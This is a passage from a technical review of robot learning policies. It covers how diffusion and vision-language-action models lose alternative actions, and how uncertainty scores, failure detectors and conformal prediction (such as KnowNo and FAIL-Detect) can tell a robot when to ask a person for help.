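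Zhang and colleagues partly blame the random pairing of actions with noise during training. It makes noisy versions of clockwise and anticlockwise actions overlap, so a good network's prediction has to move from their average to one of them as the noise falls. They measured how far the predicted action changed when the noisy input moved from one option towards the other, and the trained networks showed only 5.6% of the ideal change. In the earlier two-cup calculation, with 5 cm of noise, moving the noisy position from 5 cm left to 5 cm right shifted the estimate by 19 cm. A network with 5.6% of that response would shift it by about 1 cm, and nearly all starting points would lead to the same cup.

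Their remedy changes only the pairing. For each batch, the training program draws as many noise samples as there are action chunks and matches them so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert \tilde a_i-\epsilon_{\pi(i)}\rVert_2$$

Here ã*ᵢ* is a rescaled action chunk, ε a noise sample, *B* the batch size and π a pairing of chunks with noise samples. The matching mostly pairs noise on the right with reaches to the right, so different noise samples keep leading to different options. It begins only after some ordinary training, once the policy does the task reasonably well and still uses every option.

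In the next table, the less-used option is the one the trained policy chose less often. The first three tasks are simulated. In the last two, a humanoid robot could use either hand to put a banana on a plate or a can in a bin.

| Task | Use of less-used option: ordinary | Use of less-used option: matched noise | Task score: ordinary | Task score: matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing | 2.4% | 35.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
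| Stacking blocks | 3.3% | 20.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Placing bread | 4.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Banana to plate | 0% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can to bin | 0% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

The losses on the real robot amount to three and two fewer successes, assuming 20 attempts per policy, as the percentages imply. With so few attempts and only one trained network per method, the losses could be chance, but a simulated task suggests a possible cause. When the robot had to rotate a printed code, the ordinary policy never used one of the four options. The new method restored that option, but attempts using it succeeded only 40% of the time, and overall success fell from 86.7% to 73.3%. Policies may lose little by dropping an option when the remaining ones also work.

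With the two cups, dropping an option is riskier because only one cup is correct. A collapsed policy might settle on the right-hand cup in one training run and the left-hand cup in another. Its samples would show no spread, and it would be correct 70% or 30% of the time, depending on the run. Restoring the balance between the cups would let an engineer who drew several samples see that they disagreed, but the robot still wouldn't hedge, because it would grasp whichever cup it sampled.

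### Recording several actions from the same observation

Another way to keep several options is to change the recordings. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure called vine sampling. At randomly chosen moments in a demonstration, the program collects *k* separate actions from the demonstrator for exactly the same state, resetting the simulator between them if necessary.

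They explain the benefit with an inequality that compares three action distributions for the same observation: the demonstrator's (π_E), the recorded actions' (P̂_k), and the trained policy's (π_θ).

$$W_1(\pi_\theta,\pi_E)\;\le\;W_1(\pi_\theta,\hat P_k)+W_1(\hat P_k,\pi_E)$$

*W*₁ is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the policy copies its recordings closely, the first term on the right is small and the error depends mainly on how well the recordings represent the demonstrator. If a demonstrator reaches for the right cup 70% of the time and the left cup 30%, and the cups are 20 cm apart, one recorded action differs from this distribution by 8.4 cm on average, and ten recorded actions differ from it by about 2.2 cm.

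Chew Chia and colleagues trained diffusion policies on an artificial task with four valid groups of actions, keeping the total number of recorded actions at 1,000. The policy trained on one action per observation stayed in one group, and drawing 100 samples instead of ten barely changed this. A policy trained on 100 actions for each of ten observations used all four groups evenly. The policy trained on single actions also gave a single action for unfamiliar observations, however far they were from the training data, so its action distribution was no wider on inputs it had never seen.

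These results support the sparse-data explanation, as does another run with 100,000 recorded actions, in which the policy recovered all four groups from just one action per observation. It did so despite random noise pairing, so such pairing can't always cause collapse. Datres and colleagues had also seen an ordinary flow policy turn different starting noise into different routes. Sparse data and noise pairing may each matter under different conditions, but no experiment has yet varied both together.

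Vine sampling also worked in a simulated truck-unloading task. At one unfamiliar state with four possible grasps, ten samples from the vine-trained policy included three of them, while ten from a standard policy trained on the same number of recorded actions were all the same grasp. Success also rose when a program tried ten sampled actions in the simulator and executed the best. But collecting the vine data took about 30 times as much computation, and a person operating a real robot can't easily return every object to exactly the same place ten times.

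Vine sampling can also miss the ambiguity between the smeared cups, because it repeats the demonstration from the same state of the world, in which the same cup is correct every time. An operator who can tell the cups apart would reach for that cup in all ten repetitions, and the recordings would show no disagreement. The method captures choices that the demonstrator could have made differently. To capture ambiguity that exists only in the robot's image, the developer would have to swap the cups between repetitions while keeping the smeared image the same.

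### The open question for large models

None of these experiments settles what happens in large VLAs trained on many tasks. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned π0 but compared only its success rates, and they leave open how often several options appear in multi-task training. Chew Chia and colleagues don't know whether large robot models have enough data to leave the sparse regime. According to *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), π0's training data contain 903 million timesteps from 68 tasks, or about 13 million per task. But neighbouring frames of one recording look nearly alike and show the same choice, so the number of independent choices is far smaller.

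A VLA could produce different motions for different instructions and still have only one option for each combination of image and instruction. *APT* (2026) treats the actions that fit an image as a distribution with several modes, which the instruction then narrows. For example, a kitchen scene may allow a robot to open a drawer or lift a pan, and the instruction selects one. The diversity that evolutionary search exploits doesn't show that a policy keeps several options open, because small variations around one motion may be enough for such a search.

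The design of the VLA may also matter. *Benchmarking the Generality of Vision-Language-Action Models* reports that diffusion sampling and token-by-token generation lead to different patterns of collapse and overconfidence on unfamiliar data, so a result for π0.5 might not hold for OpenVLA.

To measure this directly, an experimenter would need training data in which the correct split between options is known. They could fine-tune a VLA on recordings that begin with nearly identical smeared images of the two cups and share the same instruction, with the robot reaching right in 70% of them and left in 30%. They would then save one of these images, draw 100 action chunks from it without moving the robot, and count how many head for each cup. They would repeat the count on copies of the image with slightly altered brightness or a shift of a few pixels, changes that don't make the cups easier to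 tell apart. They should repeat the whole procedure over several training runs, since the runs of Zhang and colleagues settled on different options.

| What the policy has learned | 100 samples from one image | Slightly altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Several options per image | About 70 right and 30 left | Similar proportions |
| One option per image, with sharp switching | All to one cup | All to one cup, but the cup changes between images |
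| One option for all such images | All to one cup | All to the same cup, which may differ between training runs |

If all 100 samples went to the right-hand cup, the experimenter could be 95% confident that the policy gave the left-hand cup a probability below 3%. Success rates can't replace this count, because all three policies could grasp the correct cup equally well when the lens was clean.

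## Does a policy's own output reveal when it is about to fail?

In a laboratory, an engineer can sample 100 reaches from a policy and count how many go to each place, but a working robot needs a quicker check. Researchers therefore reduce the policy's output to a single score that triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold. The score is useful only if it differs between attempts that will fail and those that will succeed.

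### From outputs to scores

Policies such as OpenVLA assign a probability to each possible value, or token, for every number in an action. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, turn these probabilities into a confidence score. For OpenVLA, they take the probability of the chosen token for each of the *D* numbers in the action and average them:

$$c_t=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_k\,p^{(d)}_{t,k}$$

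Averaging confidence across the seven numbers can hide uncertainty about the one that matters. Suppose the policy gives its top choice a probability of 0.95 for six of the numbers but splits the sideways number 70 to 30 between the two cups. Its average confidence is then (6 × 0.95 + 0.7) / 7, or 91%, although it has a 30% chance of reaching for the wrong cup. Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the highest. For the sideways number, it is 0 if one cup has all the probability, 0.61 for the 70-to-30 split and 0.69 for an even split.

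Diffusion and flow policies don't output probabilities, so an engineer can instead sample several action chunks for the same image and measure how much they vary. The engineer can also compare successive chunks where they overlap. A policy that predicts 16 actions and executes eight predicts the remaining eight again after a new image arrives. If the earlier prediction goes left and the later one goes right, the policy has changed course.

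An engineer can also train several networks on the same demonstrations and compare their outputs. For flow policies, *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares the directions the networks predict as they refine noise into an action. Training several large VLAs takes a lot of compute, so Lee and Har make small random changes to the weights of one trained network and measure how much its actions change. This needs no extra training, but each altered copy adds another pass through the network. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) adapts a method from diffusion models for tracking how uncertainty about the weights spreads through the refinement steps.

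The last kind of score comes from a separate detector that learns from recorded attempts which of the policy's internal features precede failure.

### Free choice and ignorance can look the same

Suppose a policy facing two cups is told to "pick up a cup". It reaches for each cup half the time and always succeeds. If the instruction instead names one particular cup, and a smear in the camera image hides which one it is, the policy may still reach for each cup half the time, but now it succeeds only half the time. The action distribution is the same in both cases, so no score based on it alone, such as entropy or variance, can tell them apart.

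Comparing networks doesn't distinguish a free choice between cups from a hidden target. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* criticises entropy for mixing epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and isolates the epistemic part. But if every network has learned the same even split between the cups, the uncertainty counts as aleatoric in both cases, and the networks agree in both. If each network has instead collapsed onto one cup, as most of Zhang and colleagues' policies collapsed onto one direction of rotation, the networks disagree in both cases.

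| Instruction | What each network learned | Spread within one network | Disagreement between networks | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cup | Both cups, equally often | High | None | 100% |
| One cup, hidden by the smear | Both cups, equally often | High | None | 50% |
| Either cup | Only one cup, left or right | None | High | 100% |
| One cup, hidden by the smear | Only one cup, left or right | None | High | 50% |

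In the last row, all samples from one network agree, but half the time they agree on the wrong cup.

Calibration doesn't distinguish the two cases either. If free choices, which always succeed, and hidden targets, which succeed half the time, are equally common, then attempts with an even split succeed 75% of the time. A monitor that reported 75% for all of them would be perfectly calibrated, but it would give the same warning in both cases.

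Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, found that the variance among a policy's sampled actions was a poor indicator of failure. In block pushing, where the arm can go around either side, their diffusion policy's samples could vary widely whether the attempt succeeded or failed. In a simulated task where two mobile robots close a box, a variance threshold caught only 26% of failures.

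A detector that learns from outcomes has a better chance of predicting failure. The instruction affects the features inside a VLA, so a detector that uses those features could learn that an even split between cups is harmless when the instruction is "a cup" but risky when it specifies a particular cup. Its training data would have to include failures on instructions that specify a particular cup.

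### Do token probabilities match success rates?

Zollo and Zemel measured whether their confidence score agrees with the observed success rate. They tested four token-based VLAs (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on four groups of LIBERO tasks, and compressed versions of OpenVLA on three of those groups. Each of the 22 combinations of policy and task group had 500 simulated attempts. They recorded the confidence before the first movement, when a robot could still ask for help safely.

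To compute the expected calibration error, they sorted the attempts by confidence, divided them into 12 equal groups and compared each group's average confidence with its success rate:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{12}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here *B*ₘ is one of the groups and *N* is the total number of attempts. A group with 90% average confidence and 70% success has an error of 0.20. They also calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better for both. The last column below gives the Brier score of a monitor that always reports the overall success rate for that policy and task group.

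| Policy and task group | Success rate | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, LIBERO-10 | 67.4% | 0.184 | 0.260 | 0.220 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

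The first and last rows have the lowest and highest calibration errors of all 22 combinations. OpenVLA's error on the long tasks of LIBERO-10 was probably nearly all overconfidence, which would put its average confidence at about 91%. UniVLA succeeded so often on the Spatial tasks that most of its error there must have been underconfidence.

The constant does better in all 22 combinations. The comparison favors the constant, because a real monitor wouldn't have the success rate in advance. But Zollo and Zemel also replaced each confidence with the policy's own average for that task group, and the Brier score generally changed little. The confidence before the first movement therefore contains little information about which attempts will fail.

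They also tested two ways to reduce the calibration error. The first averages the policy's confidence over 20 rephrasings of the instruction, written by a language model, while the robot still follows the original wording. OpenVLA's error fell from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial tasks, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. The error barely changed for the other three policies, which they tested only on Spatial. Every rephrasing is paired with the same camera image, so this method measures sensitivity to wording and may miss a problem with the lens.

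The other method builds on Platt scaling, which passes the confidence through a fitted S-shaped curve:

$$g(c)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha c+\beta)}}$$

The constants α and β come from a held-out set of attempts with known outcomes. A single rising curve changes the reported percentages but keeps the attempts in the same order, so it can't improve the AUROC. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between the numbers in an action, such as height and wrist rotation, so they fitted a separate curve for each number and averaged the results. In some cases, this lowered the error by almost 20% compared with the best-known alternatives.

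### Looking for the moment of doubt

Confidence became more informative once the robot started moving. Zollo and Zemel found that OpenVLA's calibration error fell sharply until about halfway through an attempt, then levelled off or rose again. The difference in confidence between successful and failed attempts was also usually largest around the middle. Near the end, a policy could assign a high probability to its next movement even after the task had become impossible.

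Tang and colleagues tried to isolate brief periods of high entropy, since averaging over the whole attempt dilutes them. Suppose entropy is 0.5 throughout a 400-step attempt, except for 20 consecutive steps at 2.5. The overall average is 0.6, only slightly above normal, but the highest average over any 60-step window is 1.17.

Tang and colleagues used this highest window average as their score. They then weighted steps at which the commanded motion changed direction differently from other steps, and gave the seven numbers in an action different weights. They used a search program to tune the window length and the weights on half of the recorded attempts, and tested the score on the other half. The table gives the AUROC for OpenVLA.

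| LIBERO task group | Average entropy | Highest 70-step window | Window with tuned weights | Settings tuned only on Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.936 | – |
| Object | 0.542 | 0.765 | 0.793 | 0.780 |
| Goal | 0.641 | 0.837 | 0.811 | 0.819 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.468 | 0.699 | 0.838 | 0.715 |

On the first three groups, the window accounts for most or all of the improvement. How heavily steps with a change of direction are weighted seems to matter little on these tasks, though Tang and colleagues regard such changes as a sign of trouble. The settings tuned for Object and Goal gave those steps very little weight, while settings tuned on Spatial gave them a lot and worked about as well.

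Longer attempts contain more windows, which raises the highest window average even if the policy behaves normally. If failed attempts ran until the time limit, part of the improvement could come from their length. A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee a good alarm. On the Object tasks, the tuned score classified 69.2% of attempts correctly, but predicting success every time would have done about as well, since OpenVLA succeeded in 68% of all attempts.

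In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained a small transformer to detect when a real robot arm should ask for help instead of continuing. The arm ran π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens. For each token, the transformer receives the entropy, the negative log-probability, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. An annotator had labelled each step by whether the proposed action would advance the task.

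The table below compares the detector with an entropy threshold set to catch at least 80% of the steps that needed help. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of needed alarms that are given; 1 is perfect. The last column is the F1 score of a robot that asks for help at every step, calculated from the share of steps that needed help, which the published results imply was about 27% in the first test and 43% in the second.

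| Test | Trained detector | Entropy threshold | Asking at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements, 160 attempts | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Moved or unseen objects, 469 attempts | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The detector worked well in familiar arrangements, where it caught 78% of the steps that needed help. With moved or unseen objects, it caught only 43%, and its F1 score fell below that of asking for help at every step. It still classified 69% of these steps correctly, while always asking would have been right on fewer than half. The entropy threshold did little better than always asking in familiar arrangements and slightly worse with moved or unseen objects.

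The annotations also affected how often the detector interrupted. Karli and colleagues trained another version using only labels for whether each attempt had succeeded. It triggered 0.12 help requests per successful attempt, compared with 0.71 for the version trained with labels for every step. In failed attempts, however, its first request came at step 7.9 on average instead of step 5.6, leaving a person less time to intervene.

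### When the motion contradicts itself

Agia and colleagues built a monitor for diffusion policies called STAC, which measures disagreement between successive chunks. Comparing two individual samples would confuse a change of plan with ordinary randomness, so STAC draws a batch of samples at each prediction and compares the two distributions over the moments they share. It adds up the differences during the attempt:

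$$\eta_t=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

The robot executes *k* actions per prediction, and by time *t* it has made *j* predictions after the first. For the moments that both predictions cover, π̄ is the earlier prediction, π̃ is the later one, and *D̂* is the estimated distance between them. Agia and colleagues set the alarm at the 95th percentile of the final sums from successful attempts, so calibrating STAC required no failed attempts.

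The tests used objects of unfamiliar sizes or in unfamiliar positions. In block pushing, only this method averaged above 90% across two measures, the share of failures it caught and the share of successes in which it raised no alarm. In box closing, it caught 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successes. A monitor that measured how unfamiliar the images looked did worse, because it raised an alarm in every attempt with an unfamiliar box, including the 41% that succeeded.

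On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and variance caught six, and each raised one false alarm in ten successes. This sample is too small to show which method is better. STAC's summed score also grows as an attempt continues, so it partly reflects elapsed time. But the other methods summed their scores in the same way, so this doesn't explain STAC's advantage in block pushing.

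STAC is worse at detecting failure when a policy is consistently wrong. Once the arm has begun to reach for the wrong cup, each new chunk may agree with the last, and the sum stays low. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught only 44% of them. Agia and colleagues added GPT-4o or Claude, general models that can interpret images, to check from video whether the robot was making progress. The combination caught 93%.

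Other monitors check the motion that the policy commands. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) compared several of these monitors on three policies in simulation. A diffusion policy and VQ-BeT, which chooses from a learned list of action codes, pushed blocks. ACT, which predicts continuous action chunks, transferred a cube between two arms. The table gives the AUROC for predicting failure from a whole attempt.

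| Measurement | VQ-BeT | Diffusion policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Share of steps with a change of direction | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

The values of 0.52 for ACT and 0.41 for the diffusion policy therefore apply to counting speed-limit violations, and not to policy uncertainty in general. They matter because Gupta describes speed checks as the most common safety mechanism in VLA deployment code. A speed limit may still prevent injury or damage, but in these tests it didn't show whether the task would fail. (Suh and colleagues did find joints exceeding their speed limits in most frozen-camera episodes, so speed checks might be more useful for camera faults.)

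Changes of direction were informative for all three policies, but Gupta calculated them over complete attempts. If an arm missed the cup and then moved back and forth, the score would rise too late to prevent the mistake. A smooth reach for the wrong cup would produce no warning. The comparison also included only 100 block-pushing attempts per policy and 50 with ACT, all with good camera images.

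### Reading the policy's internal features

*SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on a policy's internal features, from both successful and failed attempts, to produce a single estimate of the likelihood of failure. It argues that VLA features contain similar information about success and failure across tasks, so the detector can also work on tasks absent from its training data. *SAFE* tests this with OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, in simulation and on real robots, and reports better failure detection on unseen tasks than the other methods in its comparison.

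This approach doesn't depend on the form of the policy's output, which is an advantage for flow policies such as π0, but it requires developers to collect failed attempts, which they often discard.

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of OpenVLA's camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered its success rate on five simulated tasks from 57% to 17%. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activity in one layer of the network to recognise the steps shortly before a failure.

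Within failed attempts, the probe distinguished steps close to the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. This figure doesn't measure how well the probe separates failed attempts from successful ones. The comparison method measured how much OpenVLA's actions varied across several slightly shifted copies of each image. Its AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing.

The probe's 0.972 probably overstates how well it would work on new attempts. The training and test attempts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. A program also labelled the time of each failure using rules, such as the arm making no progress or running out of time, and nobody checked these labels. The probe might have learned to recognise a late stage of the task instead of an approaching failure.

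Mahato and Ren also applied the probe, without retraining, to images shifted by camera jitter. On failed attempts its AUROC was 0.689, which is better than guessing but far below the result for the black rectangle. The probe must therefore have learned something beyond the rectangle, possibly a general sign of poor image quality.

With clean images, the probe started a new warning 3.32 times per attempt on average. This is partly because the threshold was set at the 95th percentile of scores from clean images, so one clean step in 20 would exceed it by design, or 20 steps in an attempt of 400. Some warnings may also have been justified, since OpenVLA failed in 43% of ordinary attempts with clean images. A robot that called a person at every warning would call about three times per attempt. A higher threshold would reduce the calls but miss more failures.

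### Damaged cameras and unfamiliar tasks

A robot can succeed despite a damaged image, so a useful monitor has to respond to the risk of failure and not just to the damage. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) altered what the policy observed at the start of a task, then compared how easily an uncertainty score detected each alteration with how much the success rate fell. The alterations that were easier to detect also tended to reduce success more, with rank correlations between 0.75 and 0.79 for three scores (1 would mean identical rankings). But mild image noise raised some scores with no observed drop in success rate.

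These correlations are across types and strengths of alteration, so they don't show whether the scores can identify which attempts will fail under the same alteration. With a smear of fixed size, for instance, the arm may succeed when the smear covers an empty part of the table and fail when it covers the cups. A monitor that only detects smears would give both attempts the same score.

The most useful signal depends on the type of policy. For token-based policies, the evidence suggests that entropy over short windows, or a detector trained on the entropy pattern, works better than entropy averaged over the whole attempt. For diffusion policies, disagreement between successive chunks has the best support, except when the policy is consistently wrong. Flow-based VLAs can use disagreement between networks or a detector trained on internal features. A regression policy has no spread to measure,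 so the options are to read its internal features, watch for changes of direction, or alter its weights as Lee and Har do.

The tests mostly cover damaged images and unfamiliar tasks separately. Mahato and Ren used damaged images, but on the tasks used to train their probe. *SAFE* used unseen tasks. Karli and colleagues also applied their detector to simulated tasks after training it only on the real robot. Its F1 score for predicting failed attempts was 0.75, compared with 0.92 for a detector trained in the simulator. The simulated cameras worked normally, however. None of these experiments measures how well a detector works when a camera fails during a task the detector was not trained on.

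Any score that relies on detecting unfamiliar images would have particular trouble with a frozen camera, because the frozen image looks normal. The only sign of the fault is that the picture stays the same while the joint readings change. A short program could detect this without the policy's output by checking whether successive frames are exactly the same while the arm is moving.

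## Can conformal prediction tell a robot when to ask for help?

A robot needs a threshold on its uncertainty score to decide when to ask for help. Conformal prediction sets that threshold using held-out cases with known answers, so that errors stay below a rate the engineer chooses. The method works with any network, even one whose probabilities are badly calibrated. But new cases must come from the same source as the held-out ones, so the limit on errors is no longer guaranteed if the camera lens picks up a new smear.

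### Choosing the threshold

The simplest version applies when the robot chooses from a short list of options, such as "left cup", "right cup" and "neither".

1. The engineer collects *N* held-out cases and records the correct option for each.
2. Each case gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
3. The engineer chooses an error rate ε and sorts the scores. The threshold is the ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
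4. In a new case, the program computes 1 minus the probability of every option and keeps the options at or below the threshold.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person.

With 99 cases and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, since 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the lowest 90, and in that event the correct option stays on the list. In symbols, for a new case *x* with correct option *y* and list *C*(*x*),

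$$P\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\epsilon$$

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.80. The program then keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. The table applies this threshold to three images of the two cups, and the right-hand cup is the correct choice in each.

| Image | Left | Right | Neither | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 | Right | Takes the right cup |
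| Lightly smeared | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Left, right | Asks |
| Heavily smeared | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Left | Takes the wrong cup |

With the light smear, the rule makes the robot ask for help, which prevents a mistake because the model gave the wrong cup the highest probability. With the heavy smear, the model gives the wrong cup a probability of 0.97, so only that option remains and the robot acts. The calculation is correct in both cases, but conformal prediction can't correct the model's probabilities. It can keep such errors within the 10% allowance only if they are as rare in use as they were among the 99 cases.

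A poor model makes the robot ask more often. If the model often gave the correct option a probability of only 0.05 in the held-out cases, the threshold would rise to 0.95, and most lists would contain several options. A very low threshold can also make the robot ask. At 0.40, the program would keep only options with a probability of at least 0.60, so the list for the light smear would be empty.

The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, and the one actually collected may contain too many easy cases. With 99 cases, there is a 1% chance that the true rate for that set is below about 82%. The engineer can guard against this by calibrating for a lower error rate than required.

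### KnowNo: a planner that asks

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule to robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, handles instructions such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here". KnowNo then has the model pick a letter and uses each letter's probability as the confidence in that option. It uses letters rather than whole sentences because a sentence's probability depends heavily on its length.

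If more than one plan remains, the robot shows the list to a person, who picks the correct plan or stops the robot if that plan is missing. The robot chooses a wrong plan only when the correct one is not on the list, so limiting how often this happens also limits how often tasks fail. Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 cases and wanted to be 99% certain that those particular cases would give the promised success rate. For a target of 85% success, this means calibrating for an error rate of about 11% instead of 15%.

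In a task with several steps, a 90% chance of keeping the correct plan at each step doesn't give a 90% chance of keeping it throughout. Over five independent steps, the chance falls to 59%. Real steps aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a whole sequence as one case and score it by its worst step. If the correct plans had probabilities of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.25, the sequence's score would be 0.75, which is one minus the lowest probability. The resulting threshold applies at every step, and the guarantee covers the whole sequence.

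In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague about the object, the number or the position. KnowNo stayed closer overall to the 85% target than the alternatives, which included asking the language model directly whether it was certain. In two tests on real robots, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly hidden preferences, and a mobile robot in an office kitchen moved or threw away objects. The table compares KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of probability until their total reaches a set level. Ren and colleagues tuned that level so that both rules chose correct plans equally often in simulation.

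| Test and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food sorting, never asking | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of cases |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of cases |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | None |

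Ren and colleagues report that the robot needed 10 to 24% less help overall, with the largest reductions on the most ambiguous instructions. It still asked often, making at least one request in 92% of food-sorting trials, compared with 100% under the simpler rule.

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever plan it chooses. In the kitchen tests, it sometimes couldn't. KnowNo chose a correct plan in 87% of cases, above its target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the language model describes the scene accurately. That text can come from an object detector that processes the camera image. If a smear makes the detector report the metal bowl as plastic, the language model receives a clear but false description, with nothing to indicate that the robot should ask for help.

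The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone, so an 85% target doesn't mean that an unaided action has an 85% chance of being right. In the kitchen, the robot acted without asking in 33% of cases, and the plan was wrong in 13% of all cases. If every wrong plan came from an unaided choice, about 39% of its unaided choices were wrong. The true figure may be much lower, since some of the lists shown to a person may also have lacked the correct plan.

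When Ren and colleagues replaced KnowNo's original language model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, the new model was biased towards the letters D and E, whichever plans they labelled. The robot still chose correct plans 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, because calibration compensated for the worse probabilities by making it ask more often.

### Why a motion is harder to put on a list

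A policy that outputs motions usually produces a table of continuous numbers instead of choosing among five letters. Conformal prediction can handle such numbers, but it then produces a range of values instead of a list, so "exactly one option remains" no longer has a clear meaning.

The regression policy aims 4 cm right of centre, but the correct cup is at +10 cm in 70% of cases and at −10 cm in the other 30%, so its error is either 6 cm or 14 cm. To cover 90% of cases, a range around its aim has to extend 14 cm either side, from −10 to +18 cm. That range includes both cups, but also the bare table between them. A person couldn't tell from it that there were two sensible choices, and the robot couldn't use it to ask which cup was correct.

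An engineer could sample many motions from a generative policy, group them into clusters and treat each cluster as an option. This would work only if the policy still produced reaches toward both cups. If it now reaches for only one, there is a single option and the robot acts without asking for help.

Karli and colleagues add that motion errors often build up gradually. An arm may drift a few millimetres at each step without any single output that a person would call the wrong option, whereas a planner that chooses the metal bowl makes one identifiable mistake.

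### Calibrating on successful attempts

Two systems from 2025 avoid the list by checking whether the current attempt still resembles successful ones. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, FAIL-Detect, which computes a score at each prediction. The score usually measures how much the current images and joint readings differ from those in successful demonstrations. If it crosses a threshold, the system reports a failure.

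The threshold changes during the attempt, because a score that is normal during a difficult grasp may be alarming while the arm is crossing an empty table. To set it, the engineer records successful attempts by the trained policy and divides them into two groups. The first group gives the average score μ(*t*) at each time *t*. For each attempt *i* in the second group, the program finds the largest departure from that average at any time:

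$$R_i=\max_t\frac{|\eta_i(t)-\mu(t)|}{s(t)}$$

Here η is the score and *s*(*t*) is a scaling factor that can allow more variation at some moments than at others. If *k* is the conformal threshold for these largest departures, the alarm sounds when the score exceeds

$$\gamma(t)=\mu(t)+k\,s(t)$$

Taking the maximum over time makes the error rate apply to whole attempts. A limit on single steps, such as the one Mahato and Ren used, can allow several false warnings in one attempt. A band calibrated at 5% on whole attempts should raise no alarm in at least 95% of new successful attempts.

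Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect with diffusion and flow policies on four simulated tasks: placing a square nut on a rod, passing a hammer between two arms, moving a can and assembling a frame with a hanging tool. Partway through some attempts, they raised the scene camera by 10 cm to imitate it being knocked. The flow policy's success rate fell from 98% to 84% on the can task and from 77% to 53% on the frame task. They also had a real two-armed robot fold a towel and wipe up a spill.

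They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without an alarm. Guessing would get 50%. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures use whichever score worked best in each setting, so an engineer who had to choose one beforehand should expect somewhat lower accuracy. A learned score was the most consistent and took about 0.04 seconds per prediction. STAC, the monitor built by Agia and colleagues, took 1.45 seconds on the same hardware and usually raised its alarm after a successful attempt would have finished.

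The other system, FIPER, comes from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025). It scores how unfamiliar the images are to the policy's encoder and, separately, the entropy of a batch of sampled action chunks. It sums each score over a short window of recent predictions and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. It requires both because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and its actions can vary for harmless reasons.

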